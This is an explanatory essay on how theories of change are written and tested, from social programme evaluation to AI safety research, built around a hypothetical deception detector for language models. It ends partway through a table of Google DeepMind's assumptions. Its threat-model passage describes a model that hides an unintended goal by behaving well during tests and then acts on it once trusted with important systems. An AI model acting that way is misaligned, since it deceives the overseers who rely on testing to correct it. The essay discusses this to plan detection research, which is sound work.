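# Theories of change in AI safety research: how they are written, tested and revised, and who writes them

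## What a theory of change is, and how it differs from a research agenda

A theory of change is an explicit account of how and why people expect an activity to produce an outcome, and of the assumptions behind each step. Charities, foundations and government agencies write them to plan social programmes and to judge them afterwards. Researchers in AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, have adopted the practice and use it to choose between projects and to explain why a technical result should make a difference outside the laboratory.

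The term "theory of change" comes from programme evaluation, the branch of social research that examines whether public and charitable programmes work. Evaluators studying job training, drug prevention and neighbourhood renewal worked out many of the distinctions that AI safety researchers now need.

### Origins in programme evaluation

In his 1967 book *Evaluative Research*, the American sociologist Edward Suchman distinguished two reasons that programmes fail. Either the staff never carried out the planned activities, which is implementation failure, or they did and the expected effect did not follow, which is theory failure. Trying again and doing the work properly makes sense after an implementation failure, but after a theory failure, running the same programme better only wastes more money.

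The best short history of the idea is a 1997 chapter by Carol Weiss, a sociologist who helped create the field of evaluation. Rogers (2007) looked back on the chapter ten years later in *Theory-Based Evaluation*. One study Weiss describes shows how failures of implementation and theory can occur together. Cohen and Rice followed a programme that tried to prevent adolescent drug use by involving parents. The programme struggled to engage parents, which was a failure of implementation. But even the parents who attended did not monitor their children's friendships, because they did not believe the friends used drugs. This was a failure of theory, and better recruitment would not have fixed it.

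Weiss had argued for studying the steps between a programme and its outcome as early as 1972. Her example was a programme in which teachers visit pupils' homes to raise reading scores. A teacher who has seen the home may understand the family's culture and teach in terms the child finds comfortable. Parents may learn what the school expects and help with homework. Or the visit may reveal a health problem that has been holding the child back. An evaluator who measures only reading scores cannot tell which route worked, or where one broke down.

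In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Weiss applied the argument to a harder case. American foundations were paying for initiatives that tried to improve health care, schools, housing and employment in a poor neighbourhood all at once. Evaluators could not randomly assign residents to such a programme because it covered the whole neighbourhood. Weiss proposed that evaluators set out the "theories of change" behind each initiative in as much detail as possible, then collect data on every assumption to learn which ones failed and where.

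Weiss tried the first half of this herself, by reading programme documents and listing the assumptions that seemed to underlie them. One was that about half a million dollars per community per year would make a significant difference, although the War on Poverty of the 1960s had spent far more. Another was that separate public agencies would coordinate their services at neighbourhood level, although every study of such coordination that she knew of had found it extraordinarily difficult to change how agencies and their workers behave. So a written theory could be useful before anyone collected new data, because a reader could compare it with the results of earlier programmes.

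Weiss also saw a use for it among colleagues. She imagined a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who wants children to show that they know their numbers and colours before they receive approval. Each has an unstated theory of how the preschool helps children, and their efforts may cancel out.

Weiss wrote the paper for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation whose Roundtable on Community Change then turned the idea into a working method. By 2004, the Roundtable was recommending the method for planning as well as evaluation (Anderson, *Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning*). Anderson's *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change* sets out a procedure for facilitators. A group agrees on a long-term goal, works backward to the conditions that must hold first, chooses a measurable indicator for each condition,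 matches activities to the conditions and finally writes down its assumptions. The group then checks whether the theory is plausible, whether it has the resources to carry it out, and whether an evaluator could test it.

Anderson is stricter than Weiss in wanting every condition on the map to be necessary for the goal and the whole set to be sufficient. Weiss allowed for several possible routes to the same goal, and advised evaluators to follow each one until the evidence showed that it no longer led there. Weiss's version suits research better, because few research groups could honestly claim that their project is necessary for anything as large as the safe development of AI.

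### Activities, outputs, outcomes, impact and assumptions

Five terms cover most of what goes into a theory of change. Organisations use them differently, and Rogers complained in 2007 that the labels had multiplied without consistent definitions, but the meanings below are common. The example, a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people, comes from Weiss's 1995 paper.

| Term | Meaning | In the job-training programme |
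|---|---|---|
| Activities | What the staff do | Teach a trade, and habits such as punctuality and getting along with supervisors |
| Outputs | The direct products of that work, which staff can usually count | Classes held; young people who complete the course |
| Outcomes | Changes in people or institutions that follow from the outputs | Graduates look for work, employers hire them, and they stay in the job |
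| Impact | The effect on the larger problem that prompted the programme | Less crime, drug use and dependence on welfare |
| Assumptions | The beliefs that connect each step to the next | Young people lack jobs mainly because they lack skills and work habits; suitable jobs exist; employers will hire the graduates |

Planners most often leave out the row of assumptions. Weiss broke the programme down into more than a dozen small steps, each of which can go wrong. Young people must hear about the course, sign up and attend regularly. The teaching must be good. Jobs at adequate pay must be available in the trades taught, and employers must be supportive enough for the new workers to stay. Weiss thought the number of doubtful links explained why job training usually achieves so little. At best, the employment rate is perhaps 5 to 10 per cent higher among participants than among other people.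 Policy circles considered a San Diego programme a great success because employment after two years was about 6 per cent higher among its participants than in a control group. Some of that difference had faded by the fifth year.

Some assumptions are load-bearing, meaning that most of the value of the planned work depends on them. The programme would lose some of its value if the trainers were mediocre. But if young people are out of work because the local economy offers no entry-level jobs, it loses nearly all of its value, however good the teaching. Weiss listed rival explanations of youth unemployment, including a lack of transport, a lack of child care and the better pay of illegal work. Each challenges the belief the programme depends on, that missing skills are the main obstacle.

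Outcomes also need precise wording. Anderson's example is Project Superwoman, a lightly fictionalised programme that trains survivors of domestic violence in trades such as plumbing and carpentry. Its indicator requires 90 per cent of graduates to stay in a job for at least six months and earn at least 12 dollars an hour. This leaves much less room for argument about whether the programme has succeeded than "long-term employment at a livable wage" would.

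### Why a logic model is not enough

Many organisations mistake a logic model for a theory of change. A logic model is a diagram of stages, typically a row of boxes for inputs (money, staff, equipment), activities, outputs, outcomes and impact, with arrows between them. It helps people who are used to reporting how busy they have been, because it turns their attention to results. But Rogers pointed out that the arrows are usually unlabelled. Without labels, the diagram shows that the planners expect outcomes to follow outputs but doesn't explain why.

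The missing part is the mechanism. Weiss's 1997 chapter gives the example of a contraceptive counselling programme, where pregnancies may fall after the counselling begins. The counselling is the activity, and the mechanism is whatever it sets off in the women who attend. They may learn facts they did not know, gain the confidence to assert themselves with a partner, or find that the programme's mere existence weakens a taboo against family planning. A logic model would look the same in all these cases, but the advice to someone who wants to repeat the programme elsewhere would differ. A leaflet might be a cheap substitute if pregnancies fell because the women learned new facts, but it would probably achieve little if they fell because the women gained confidence.

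Rogers recommended an example by Pawson and Tilley, two British evaluators, who wrote out how closed-circuit cameras might reduce car theft in car parks. The cameras might lead to the capture and removal of thieves, or they might deter thieves who fear capture. An investigator should expect different findings depending on the mechanism. For example, the cameras could reduce theft without any arrests if they work by deterrence, but not if they work by capture.

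Labelling an arrow can also expose a weak plan at the drafting stage. Anderson describes a group that wanted to improve the look of its neighbourhoods by bringing every property up to the legal standard. The group planned to distribute the regulations and run workshops for owners. The label on that arrow would be that owners will repair their buildings once they know the rules. That holds only if ignorance was the obstacle and the owners can afford the repairs. Some landlords may already know the rules and respond only to the threat of a fine.

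A theory of change can still be a poor one. Weiss found many of the theories behind programmes simplistic or plainly wrong, and ten years later Rogers still found health campaigns that relied on the discredited idea that better knowledge changes attitudes and thereby behaviour. Daniel Stufflebeam, an evaluator whom Rogers cites, saw little to recommend theory-based evaluation, since doing it properly is usually not feasible and doing it badly can cause harm. The limited evidence is more encouraging. *Theory based evaluation in practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published theory-based evaluations. The evaluators had not always made clear how their data bore on the theory, but in at least some cases the approach had identified unnecessary parts of a programme or the changes that came between activity and result. Six papers are too few to establish how often the method is worth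 the effort, but they suggest that its benefits depend on someone checking the links in the theory.

### One deception detector, described in five ways

AI safety covers several kinds of work. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and developers and outside bodies often run them before a release. AI governance research concerns the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* divides this research into work that clarifies problems, work that identifies options and work that recommends priorities.

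People in all these areas write planning documents, and they do not always distinguish between the different kinds. Suppose a research group wants to build a tool for detecting deception in a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. The tool monitors the model's internal activity while the model writes an answer, and flags activity that resembles patterns found in earlier examples of deliberate falsehood. The group could describe this project in at least five ways.

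A **research agenda** is a set of related questions and methods that a group pursues over several projects. It would treat the detector as a series of problems to solve. Do models carry an internal signal of deception that a simple classifier can pick up? Does a detector built from one kind of lie also catch others? How can researchers collect reliable examples of deception, given that a false answer may be an honest mistake? The agenda can succeed on its own terms if the group answers every question and publishes the answers, even if no developer ever installs the detector.

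A **theory of change** has to address that last possibility. The activity is the research, and the output is a detector with evidence of how well it works. The intended outcomes are that developers run the detector on new models and hold back or repair any that it flags. The intended impact is a lower chance that a deceptive system causes serious harm. The theory assumes, among other things, that the signal persists in more capable models, that developers will accept delay because of a warning, and that retraining a flagged model removes the deception rather than just hiding it from the detector. The research agenda contained none of these assumptions, except perhaps the first. The agenda can therefore succeed while the theory of change fails, as would happen if the detector worked but developers ignored it.

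The **threat model** describes how a particular harm would come about, and it need not mention the detector. For example, a developer might train a model that ends up with a goal nobody intended. The model might behave well during tests because openly pursuing that goal would lead the developer to correct it. Reassured, the developer might then give it access to important computer systems, where it acts on the goal. The threat model defines what the detector is for, and the details of the threat affect the detector's design. If the more likely danger were a criminal using an honest and obedient model to write fraudulent letters, the threat model would be mistaken, and even an excellent detector of the model's own deception would not address that danger.

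A **theory of victory** is much wider: it describes how the world as a whole could come through the development of advanced AI safely. The LessWrong forum post *AI governance needs a theory of victory* treats such a theory as a desired endgame joined to a strategy for reaching it. One of the three theories it discusses is defensive acceleration, in which people coordinate to develop protective and safety-enhancing technology ahead of technology that favours attack. The deception detector would be one of many such protective technologies. The theory could succeed without it, and the world could still fail for other reasons, such as a war, even if the detector worked perfectly. A project's theory of change is therefore incomplete without some view of the wider problem, but the group can state its own part without first solving the whole.

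A **safety case**, the narrowest of the five, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer that wants to release a model as a customer-service assistant might cite the detector's results on that model, show that the test conversations resemble real ones, and argue that any deception the detector misses could do only limited damage in that setting. Because the argument covers one system and one decision, the developer would have to change it if it gave the same model access to bank accounts. Safety cases mainly support decisions about deployment, but some research groups also use drafts of them to plan their work, because a gap in the argument points to missing evidence.

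Evidence against one description may therefore leave the others intact. Proof that the detector fails on a new model would immediately undermine a safety case for that model. It would also weaken the theory of change, but it would not count against the threat model and might even make the threat more worrying. Researchers who have only an agenda have no place to record most of this, because an agenda lists what to study next and gives no reason to stop.

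### How the term reached AI safety, and why the field needs it

By 2023, people who plan AI governance work routinely used this vocabulary. In a Hear This Idea podcast interview that year, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, Aird, who then co-led the AI governance team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, discussed threat models, theories of victory and "intermediate goals". Intermediate goals include better monitoring of large computing clusters around the world and more government spending on security features in AI chips. Like the conditions in the middle of Anderson's map, they are worth pursuing only if there is good reason to think they lead to a further goal.

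It is harder to document how the practice of writing theories of change spread to AI safety. Aird had come to AI from an interest in malaria and extreme poverty, and aid agencies had long required applicants to submit diagrams of how a project would achieve its aims. It seems likely that others who came to AI from similar interests also brought the practice with them.

Matthijs Maas's literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives some idea of how far the vocabulary had settled. It lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems, and five terms for theories of change. Maas presented those five as ways to compare interventions in AI governance and decide which should come first. That is closer to the planning use that Anderson promoted than to Weiss's original purpose, which was to find out whether a programme's assumptions had held. The theory-of-victory post likewise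 urges people in AI governance to make their preferred theories explicit, and public where appropriate. Weiss had asked the same of social workers and foundation staff, but to prepare for collecting data.

AI safety needs written theories more than job training does, mainly because many of its researchers are trying to prevent a catastrophe. If they succeed, there will be no catastrophe, but there would also have been none if the danger had never been real. The evaluators in San Diego could compare participants with a control group and count who had a job, but nobody can compare this world with one in which the safety research was never done.

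Weiss described another advantage that social programmes sometimes have, which is that earlier research has already established the last link in the chain. People who evaluate a stop-smoking course need only find out whether participants quit, without following them for decades to count heart attacks, because medical researchers have already shown that quitting reduces illness and death. The group with the deception detector may be able to show that a developer adopted the tool, but no body of evidence connects adoption with a lower chance of catastrophe, so that link rests on argument alone.

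Another difficulty is that much of the work concerns systems that do not yet exist. Researchers test the detector on current models and hope it will work on later, more capable ones, whose design they can only guess at. A social programme also assumes that next year's participants will resemble this year's, but participants do not change in kind from one year to the next. The case for the detector depends on results carrying over to new models. That assumption can fail without any visible change in the experiments, because the tool can keep scoring well on old models while developers move to new ones on which nobody has tried it.

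## The chain from a research result to lower risk

A technical result lowers the risk from AI only if the method works on future models, the developers who matter adopt it, it arrives in time, and it changes a decision that would otherwise have gone badly. A tool for detecting deception in language models could fail to meet any of these conditions.

### Four links

A detector built on today's models could fail on a later one because the later model may represent falsehood differently, or may use concepts that people do not have and cannot label. It could also fail because the work of interpreting a model may grow faster than the model does. A group can learn something about this link by building a detector on one generation of models and testing it on the next, but it cannot test the detector on the models it fears most until someone has built them.

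The detector will reduce risk little unless the developers who might build the dangerous system use it. Adoption by five cautious companies doesn't help much if a sixth company, which doesn't use the detector, builds the first seriously deceptive model.

Time is a separate constraint, and hiring more people does not always help. If the research has four steps that each take five years and depend on the step before, it will take 20 years regardless of team size. The results may also be needed long before the dangerous system is released. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. The report was about buying aircraft, so the figure may not hold for AI, but software engineers also know the problem of adding safety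 late.

Finally, the detector must change a decision. Suppose it flags a model and the developer delays the release. The detector did not lower risk if other tests would have led to the same delay, or if the model was harmless.

Some questions help to bring these links into view for any research agenda:

- What would success look like, how would it lower the risk, and which part of the alignment problem would it solve?
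- What must be true about the way AI develops, and does the work depend on one particular kind of system?
- How long will the work take, and how far would more money or wider support shorten it?
- What happens if the work succeeds only in part, and what side effects could it have on other safety research or on AI capabilities?

It can be surprisingly hard to tell which part of the problem an agenda would solve. Iterated distillation and amplification, for example, is a proposal for training a very capable system in stages. A person works with many copies of a weaker system, developers train a new system to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. To be useful, the method would have to be ready before anyone builds an unaligned system of similar power, and cheap enough to train and run that developers choose it. Even then, it would mainly provide a good training objective and would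 not necessarily ensure that the trained system pursues that objective, so the researchers could finish their agenda and still need someone else to solve the rest.

### The adoption link

Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to study the AI safety field. The executive summary, which the organisation prepared, describes a review of 34 areas of work and 77 organisations. Its main finding is that technical and policy research reduce risk only when governments and companies adopt the recommendations, and that few people work on adoption. By a quick estimate, implementation work, such as drafting legal clauses, briefing officials and persuading legislators, receives less than 10 per cent as much funding as research.

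Dickens himself describes a narrower project. He spent three months on it and closely reviewed only advocacy about extinction risk and ways to make advanced AI go well for animals. He chose advocacy largely because he already thought it neglected, and he made no serious attempt to measure the spending. He quotes an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, based on LinkedIn profiles, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate. The two estimates count different things, and neither is careful, but both suggest that the field spends far more effort producing recommendations than getting anyone to follow them.

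A lack of spending does not prove that more spending would help. Dickens finds some encouragement in SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that he reads as a near-win because it passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. The bill also shows that a chain can fail at the last step, after drafting, lobbying and two legislative votes have succeeded. Even a willing government may need public consent before it can require a safety measure.

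Persuasion will not get every safety method adopted. Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on images with small, deliberately misleading changes. The method works, but Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in 2022 that most image classifiers in real use did without it because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive. More lobbying might have led a regulator to require the method, but reducing these drawbacks would have removed the reason for resisting it. Research on a safety method's drawbacks is therefore partly research on how to get it adopted.

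### A worked example with invented numbers

The simplest way to combine the links is to multiply their probabilities. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10 per cent risk that a deceptive AI system causes a catastrophe, and that the detector would prevent it if every link held.

| Link | Probability, given that the earlier links held | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
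| The detector works on the models that matter | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The developers who matter adopt it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| It arrives in time | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| It changes a decision that would have gone badly | 0.3 | 0.036 |

The whole chain has a 3.6 per cent chance of holding. Multiplying this by the 10 per cent risk gives a reduction of 0.36 percentage points, from 10 per cent to 9.64 per cent. This is a small change, but it is still a large benefit for the price of a research project because the risk is of a global catastrophe.

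The next step is to estimate the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. If there is an even chance that another group would have built an equally good detector at the same time, the expected counterfactual effect is half of the reduction, or 0.18 points.

Now suppose the detector also makes companies more confident, so that they deploy powerful systems sooner, and that this adds 0.2 points of risk. The work then raises the risk by 0.02 points. In symbols, the net reduction is

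R × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × (1 − c) − h

where R is the original risk, the four p's are the links, c is the chance that someone else would have done the work anyway, and h is the risk that the work adds. With the numbers above, this is 10 × 0.036 × 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.02.

The net effect depends heavily on whether h already allows for what other people would have done. If another group would have built the same detector, that detector would presumably have sped up deployment too. If 0.2 points is the total effect of the detector's existence, only half of it, 0.1 points, is due to this group, and the net effect becomes a benefit of 0.08 points. Researchers who discount the harm of their work because someone else would have done it should discount the benefit by the same amount.

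The probabilities must also be estimated for worlds where a catastrophe would otherwise happen, since only there can the detector prevent one. Developers in those worlds may be unusually rushed or careless, and so less likely to adopt it. If the chance of adoption there is 0.2 rather than 0.5, the original reduction drops from 0.36 points to about 0.14. A survey of how many companies use the tool in ordinary times could therefore lead to a large overestimate of how much it reduces risk.

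### When the arithmetic misleads

Small errors at each link build up quickly. If every link probability could reasonably be anywhere from half to one and a half times the value in the table, the reduction in risk could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 1.8 percentage points, an eighty-fold range. The difference between a score of 0.36 and one of 0.30 is therefore too small to be a good reason for choosing one project over another.

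The calculation is more useful for comparing links within a project. If the chance that the detector changes a decision rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the reduction would grow from 0.36 to 0.48 points. If the chance that it arrives in time rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the reduction would grow only to 0.42. If both improvements would take the same effort, the group should spend its next month talking to the people who decide on releases.

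Multiplying separate estimates for each link also gives the wrong answer when the links aren't independent. Suppose two links both depend on whether the leading companies take safety seriously. Each link holds with probability 0.9 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. If the two cases are equally likely, each link has an overall probability of 0.5, and multiplying gives 0.25. The correct probability that both hold is 0.41, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. With four such links, multiplying gives about 0.06, while the correct answer is about 0.33.

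A chain can also be weaker than it looks when its steps depend on each other. Perhaps the only detectors that work on very capable models are slow and expensive, and so are the ones developers are least willing to adopt. Multiplying separate estimates of the chance that a detector works and the chance that developers adopt it would then overestimate the chance of both.

Another error is to count only one route. The table assumes that developers adopt the detector voluntarily, but a regulator might require it instead. Both routes need a detector that works, which has a probability of 0.4. If it works, the remaining links on the voluntary route hold with probability 0.09. Suppose those on the regulatory route hold with probability 0.15. If the two routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.4 × (1 − 0.91 × 0.85), or about 0.09. Counting both routes therefore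 raises the estimated reduction in risk from 0.36 to about 0.9 points.

Finally, dividing a plan into enough steps can make it look hopeless. The job-training programme that Weiss analysed had more than a dozen steps. If each of twelve steps has a 90 per cent chance of going well, all of them go well 28 per cent of the time, and with 24 steps the figure is 8 per cent. But splitting a step into smaller ones should not change the probability of the whole. If a link has a probability of 0.6, the conditional probabilities of its three parts should multiply to 0.6. A cautious planner may give each part 0.8 and end up with 0.51 without noticing. To catch this, the planner can also estimate the whole chain directly, perhaps from how often similar research has changed what companies do, and look for the mistake if the two estimates are far apart.

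### Research that works indirectly

Hendrycks and Mazeika have a more basic objection to chains. They think it is simplistic to demand that every piece of research reduce risk directly, because engineers who study accidents have found that disasters rarely follow from one root cause in a simple sequence. Accidents also depend on feedback loops, tired operators, budget pressure and the attitudes of managers. Researchers who must show how a paper would directly prevent a catastrophe will tend to ignore work on these conditions.

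They therefore separate direct effects from diffuse ones. A direct effect acts on a particular hazard or way of failing. A diffuse effect changes a background condition, such as the cost of adding safety features, the quality of monitoring tools, the resources of safety teams or the pressure to beat competitors. Anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour, can have both kinds of effect. It might directly catch a system that starts behaving strangely and trigger a shutdown. More diffusely, it might reduce false alarms, so that operators keep taking alarms seriously. It might also become simple and reliable enough that a government includes it in regulation after a crisis.

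Diffuse effects are easier to claim than to refute. Almost any paper might improve "safety culture", so a researcher who claims this effect needs to say whose behaviour the work will change and how.

Indirect effects may account for most of the value of AI governance research. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) describes impact in two stages. Research first produces assets, which later help someone make an important decision well. The decision-maker may be an AI researcher, a chief executive, a general or a head of state. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared perception of risk, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections those advisers need to be heard.

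Dafoe contrasts this with a "product model", in which the value of research lies in its written answers. That model suits work on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows in advance what the product is for. He estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes instead from bringing in people with other expertise, training junior researchers and placing them in jobs, and giving authority to people who have thought carefully about long-term risks. He still thinks researchers may do best to concentrate on writing good papers, since much of the training and prestige comes from that effort.

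Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others to see the danger of an arms race early. But what happened in 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have planned for in 1913, including quarrels over Eastern Europe and the negotiators' personalities. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical ability of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that any detailed plan for international control of AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that the people who try to write one will be better prepared when the time comes.

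His own career fits the model. He left the research centre he had founded to join Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that working inside the company helped him understand its decisions better and advise more of the people who make them.

The 80 per cent figure is Dafoe's personal judgement, not derived from data. His model also makes it easier to excuse research that nobody uses, because a group can always point to the people it trained. That excuse is valid only if those people later advised someone on an important decision, so the group also needs to explain how its assets would lead to lower risk.

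Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their approach into a checklist of 15 questions that researchers can answer about a paper. Eight are about the paper's effect on future AI systems. They cover direct and diffuse effects, a future scenario in which the work would prevent a large loss of life, and four possible weaknesses. The weaknesses include results that hold only under strong assumptions, methods that depend on people being reliable, and methods that developers will drop under competitive pressure. Six questions are about the balance between safety and general capabilities, and in one of these the researchers name a way their own work could make danger arrive sooner. In the last question, they can note anything else they are unsure about.

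The sample answers on adversarial training show how the checklist works. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that this training could make an AI system's objective safer, because a powerful system pursuing a flawed objective would search for every flaw much as an attacker would. The main weakness is the loss of accuracy and the extra cost, which they mark as a source of competitive pressure. They also admit that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the general performance of language models. The checklist doesn't include any estimate of how likely each part of the story is, so an unlikely step can take up as much space as a likely one. Researchers also assess their own work, which encourages generous answers.

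### How safety research could raise risk

Half of the checklist is about capabilities because a safety improvement can also make a system more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example. A model becomes more truthful if it knows more facts, if it judges its own certainty better, or if it stops saying things it believes to be false. Knowing more facts is a general capability. They recommend that researchers report a method's effect on general capabilities next to its effect on safety, so that readers can see whether the balance between the two has improved.

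#### Critch on earlier deployment

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that some safety work fails this test because of how companies use it. In 2020 he scored ten research areas by how much he expected them to help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Work on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions received 1 out of 10, and so did work on learning human preferences. Interpretability and accountability received 8. He describes the scores as entirely subjective, but his reasoning about reliability can be set out in steps:

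1. A company releases a product when it becomes reliable enough to sell.
2. Research on reliability helps the company to reach that level sooner.
3. The product is then about as reliable on its release date as it would have been anyway, but the date is earlier.
4. The research therefore does little, directly, for humanity's long-term safety.

Critch says that anyone who calls such research harmful because of the earlier date must also show that society needs the lost time to prepare. Critics dispute the first step of his argument. They say companies care about several qualities at once, and might release a product when its reliability and speed together are good enough. Better research on reliability would then lead to products that are somewhat more reliable and somewhat slower. Critch replies that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly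 right.

Whether reliability research speeds up deployment probably depends on the kind of reliability. A company can't sell a customer-service chatbot that invents refunds, so fixing that fault will bring the launch forward. A hidden tendency to deceive might never bother a paying customer, so a detector for it would do less to speed up sales, but it would also be harder to get companies to adopt it. Commercial value makes a safety method more likely to be adopted, but it also increases the danger that the method speeds up deployment.

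Critch instead proposes that researchers anticipate what governments and the public will demand of AI companies over the next 10 to 30 years, and show that the demands are technically possible. Companies can plausibly call a demand unreasonable if a method for meeting it is ten years away, but this is harder if researchers have already published one that works. A paper can therefore lower risk even if no company uses its method voluntarily.

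#### A disputed case: ChatGPT

The 2026 essay *What just happened?*, whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how safety research may have greatly sped up AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that the raters prefer. Researchers at OpenAI who wanted to make AI safe did much of the early work on this method. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times its size. ChatGPT drew on the same techniques, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

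Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the technique, has defended the work. He believes ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good examples of dialogue. He also argues that holding back would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimate AI's abilities for longer and then advance more abruptly once they discover them. The essay argues that the raters' strong preference counts against the first claim. But people have used the second to defend speeding up one input after another, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. If all of these grow faster now, it's unclear what would be left to slow progress later.

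The essay also identifies a flaw in how many people justified their work, which was to say that someone else would do it if they did not. That someone else was often most likely to be another group of safety-minded researchers who reasoned the same way. Each group could calculate that its own contribution to the race was close to zero, although together they could have slowed it. When several groups reason alike, the right comparison is with what would happen if all of them stopped. The author relies partly on personal memory and does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad overall, but the mistake about counterfactuals does not depend on that history.

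#### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument. They are philosophers, and they ask whether safety measures could be harmful even when they do exactly what they should. Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it will not stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

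1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The paper does not insist on this conclusion, but challenges readers to say which premise is false.

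An optimist will deny that failure is certain, because safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and machines, and that the last steps towards perfection are the hardest, while causing damage takes no precision. An example with invented numbers shows how likely success must be for a safety measure to be worth having. Suppose that without the measure, an early failure is certain and does 1 unit of harm. With it, there is a chance q of avoiding failure altogether, but a failure would come later and do 10 units of harm. The expected harm with the measure is then 10 × (1 − q), which is less than 1 only if q is above 90 per cent. If the later failure would do only 2 units of harm, q has to be above 50 per cent.

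Others would accept that a failure will come but try to limit the damage. The philosophers doubt that this will be enough, since some damage is irreversible and measures that limit damage can also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that giving the climber handles could be a great idea, because handles would let her slow her fall as well as help her climb higher.

A third response is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much bigger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they doubt that AI is like this case, because an early disaster might change what happens later, for example by prompting better protection against later ones.

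The argument is strongest against measures that mainly allow development to continue, and much weaker against measures that persuade developers to stop. If a deception detector leads a company to stop training a model, or gives a government grounds to stop all developers, AI will be less powerful at the first failure than it would otherwise have been, and the third premise is false. The effect of a safety tool therefore depends on whether people stop when it finds a problem or take the absence of a warning as permission to continue.

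#### Casper's case against alignment research

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining the Harvard Kennedy School as a professor of public policy, objects on political grounds. In a 2026 interview on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent and supports a pause in AI development, but he worries less about a system escaping control than about a handful of companies holding enormous power while the public becomes steadily weaker. His case depends on roughly three premises: alignment research helps a system's creators get what they want from it, those creators will be very few, and governments cannot yet make them act in the public interest.

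Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, give some support to the first of these. They match current alignment methods with possible and actual cases of misuse, and argue that a technique for preventing harmful output can also help a government censor or manipulate. But they ask researchers to plan for this misuse and reduce it, and do not call for the research to stop.

The proposal dismayed Shapira, who already thinks that alignment teams are doing too little. The standard case for alignment research is that without it, very capable systems may pursue goals that nobody wants, including their creators. A company cannot use a superintelligent system to dominate the public if it cannot control the system at all. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which danger is greater and partly on whether the pause Casper wants takes place. If all work on superintelligence stopped, halting alignment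 research as well would do little harm for a while. But if only the alignment researchers stopped, the same few companies would go on building the systems and would understand them less.

Casper objects to only some technical safety work. About half of his research is technical, and much of that half aims to build hard-to-remove safeguards into models that anyone can download. These safeguards restrain whoever holds the model, whereas the research he wants to halt would give the model's creators more control.

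## How research programmes write down their assumptions

Critch and Casper both criticise beliefs that many research groups never state. Groups that do state theirs have used at least four forms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard the problem might be. The Shallow Review, a yearly catalogue by Arb Research, gives a theory of change of a few sentences for most research agendas. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) drafts a safety argument for a system that does not exist yet. The forms differ in how easily an outsider could tell that an assumption had failed.

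### An explicit list: Google DeepMind

Shah and colleagues plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They give evidence for each of their five assumptions and explain how the assumption affects their research. The last column of the table adds what would count against each assumption.

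| Assumption | Main evidence offered in 2025 | Effect on the research | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues: developers scale up learning and search with more computing power and data | Computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and no rival approach is close | Design safety methods for systems trained in this way | Progress stalls, or another approach overtakes this one |
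| There is no human ceiling on AI's abilities | Machines outperform the best people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures | Use AI to help people supervise AI | Abilities level off near the best human level in many fields, despite much more computing power |
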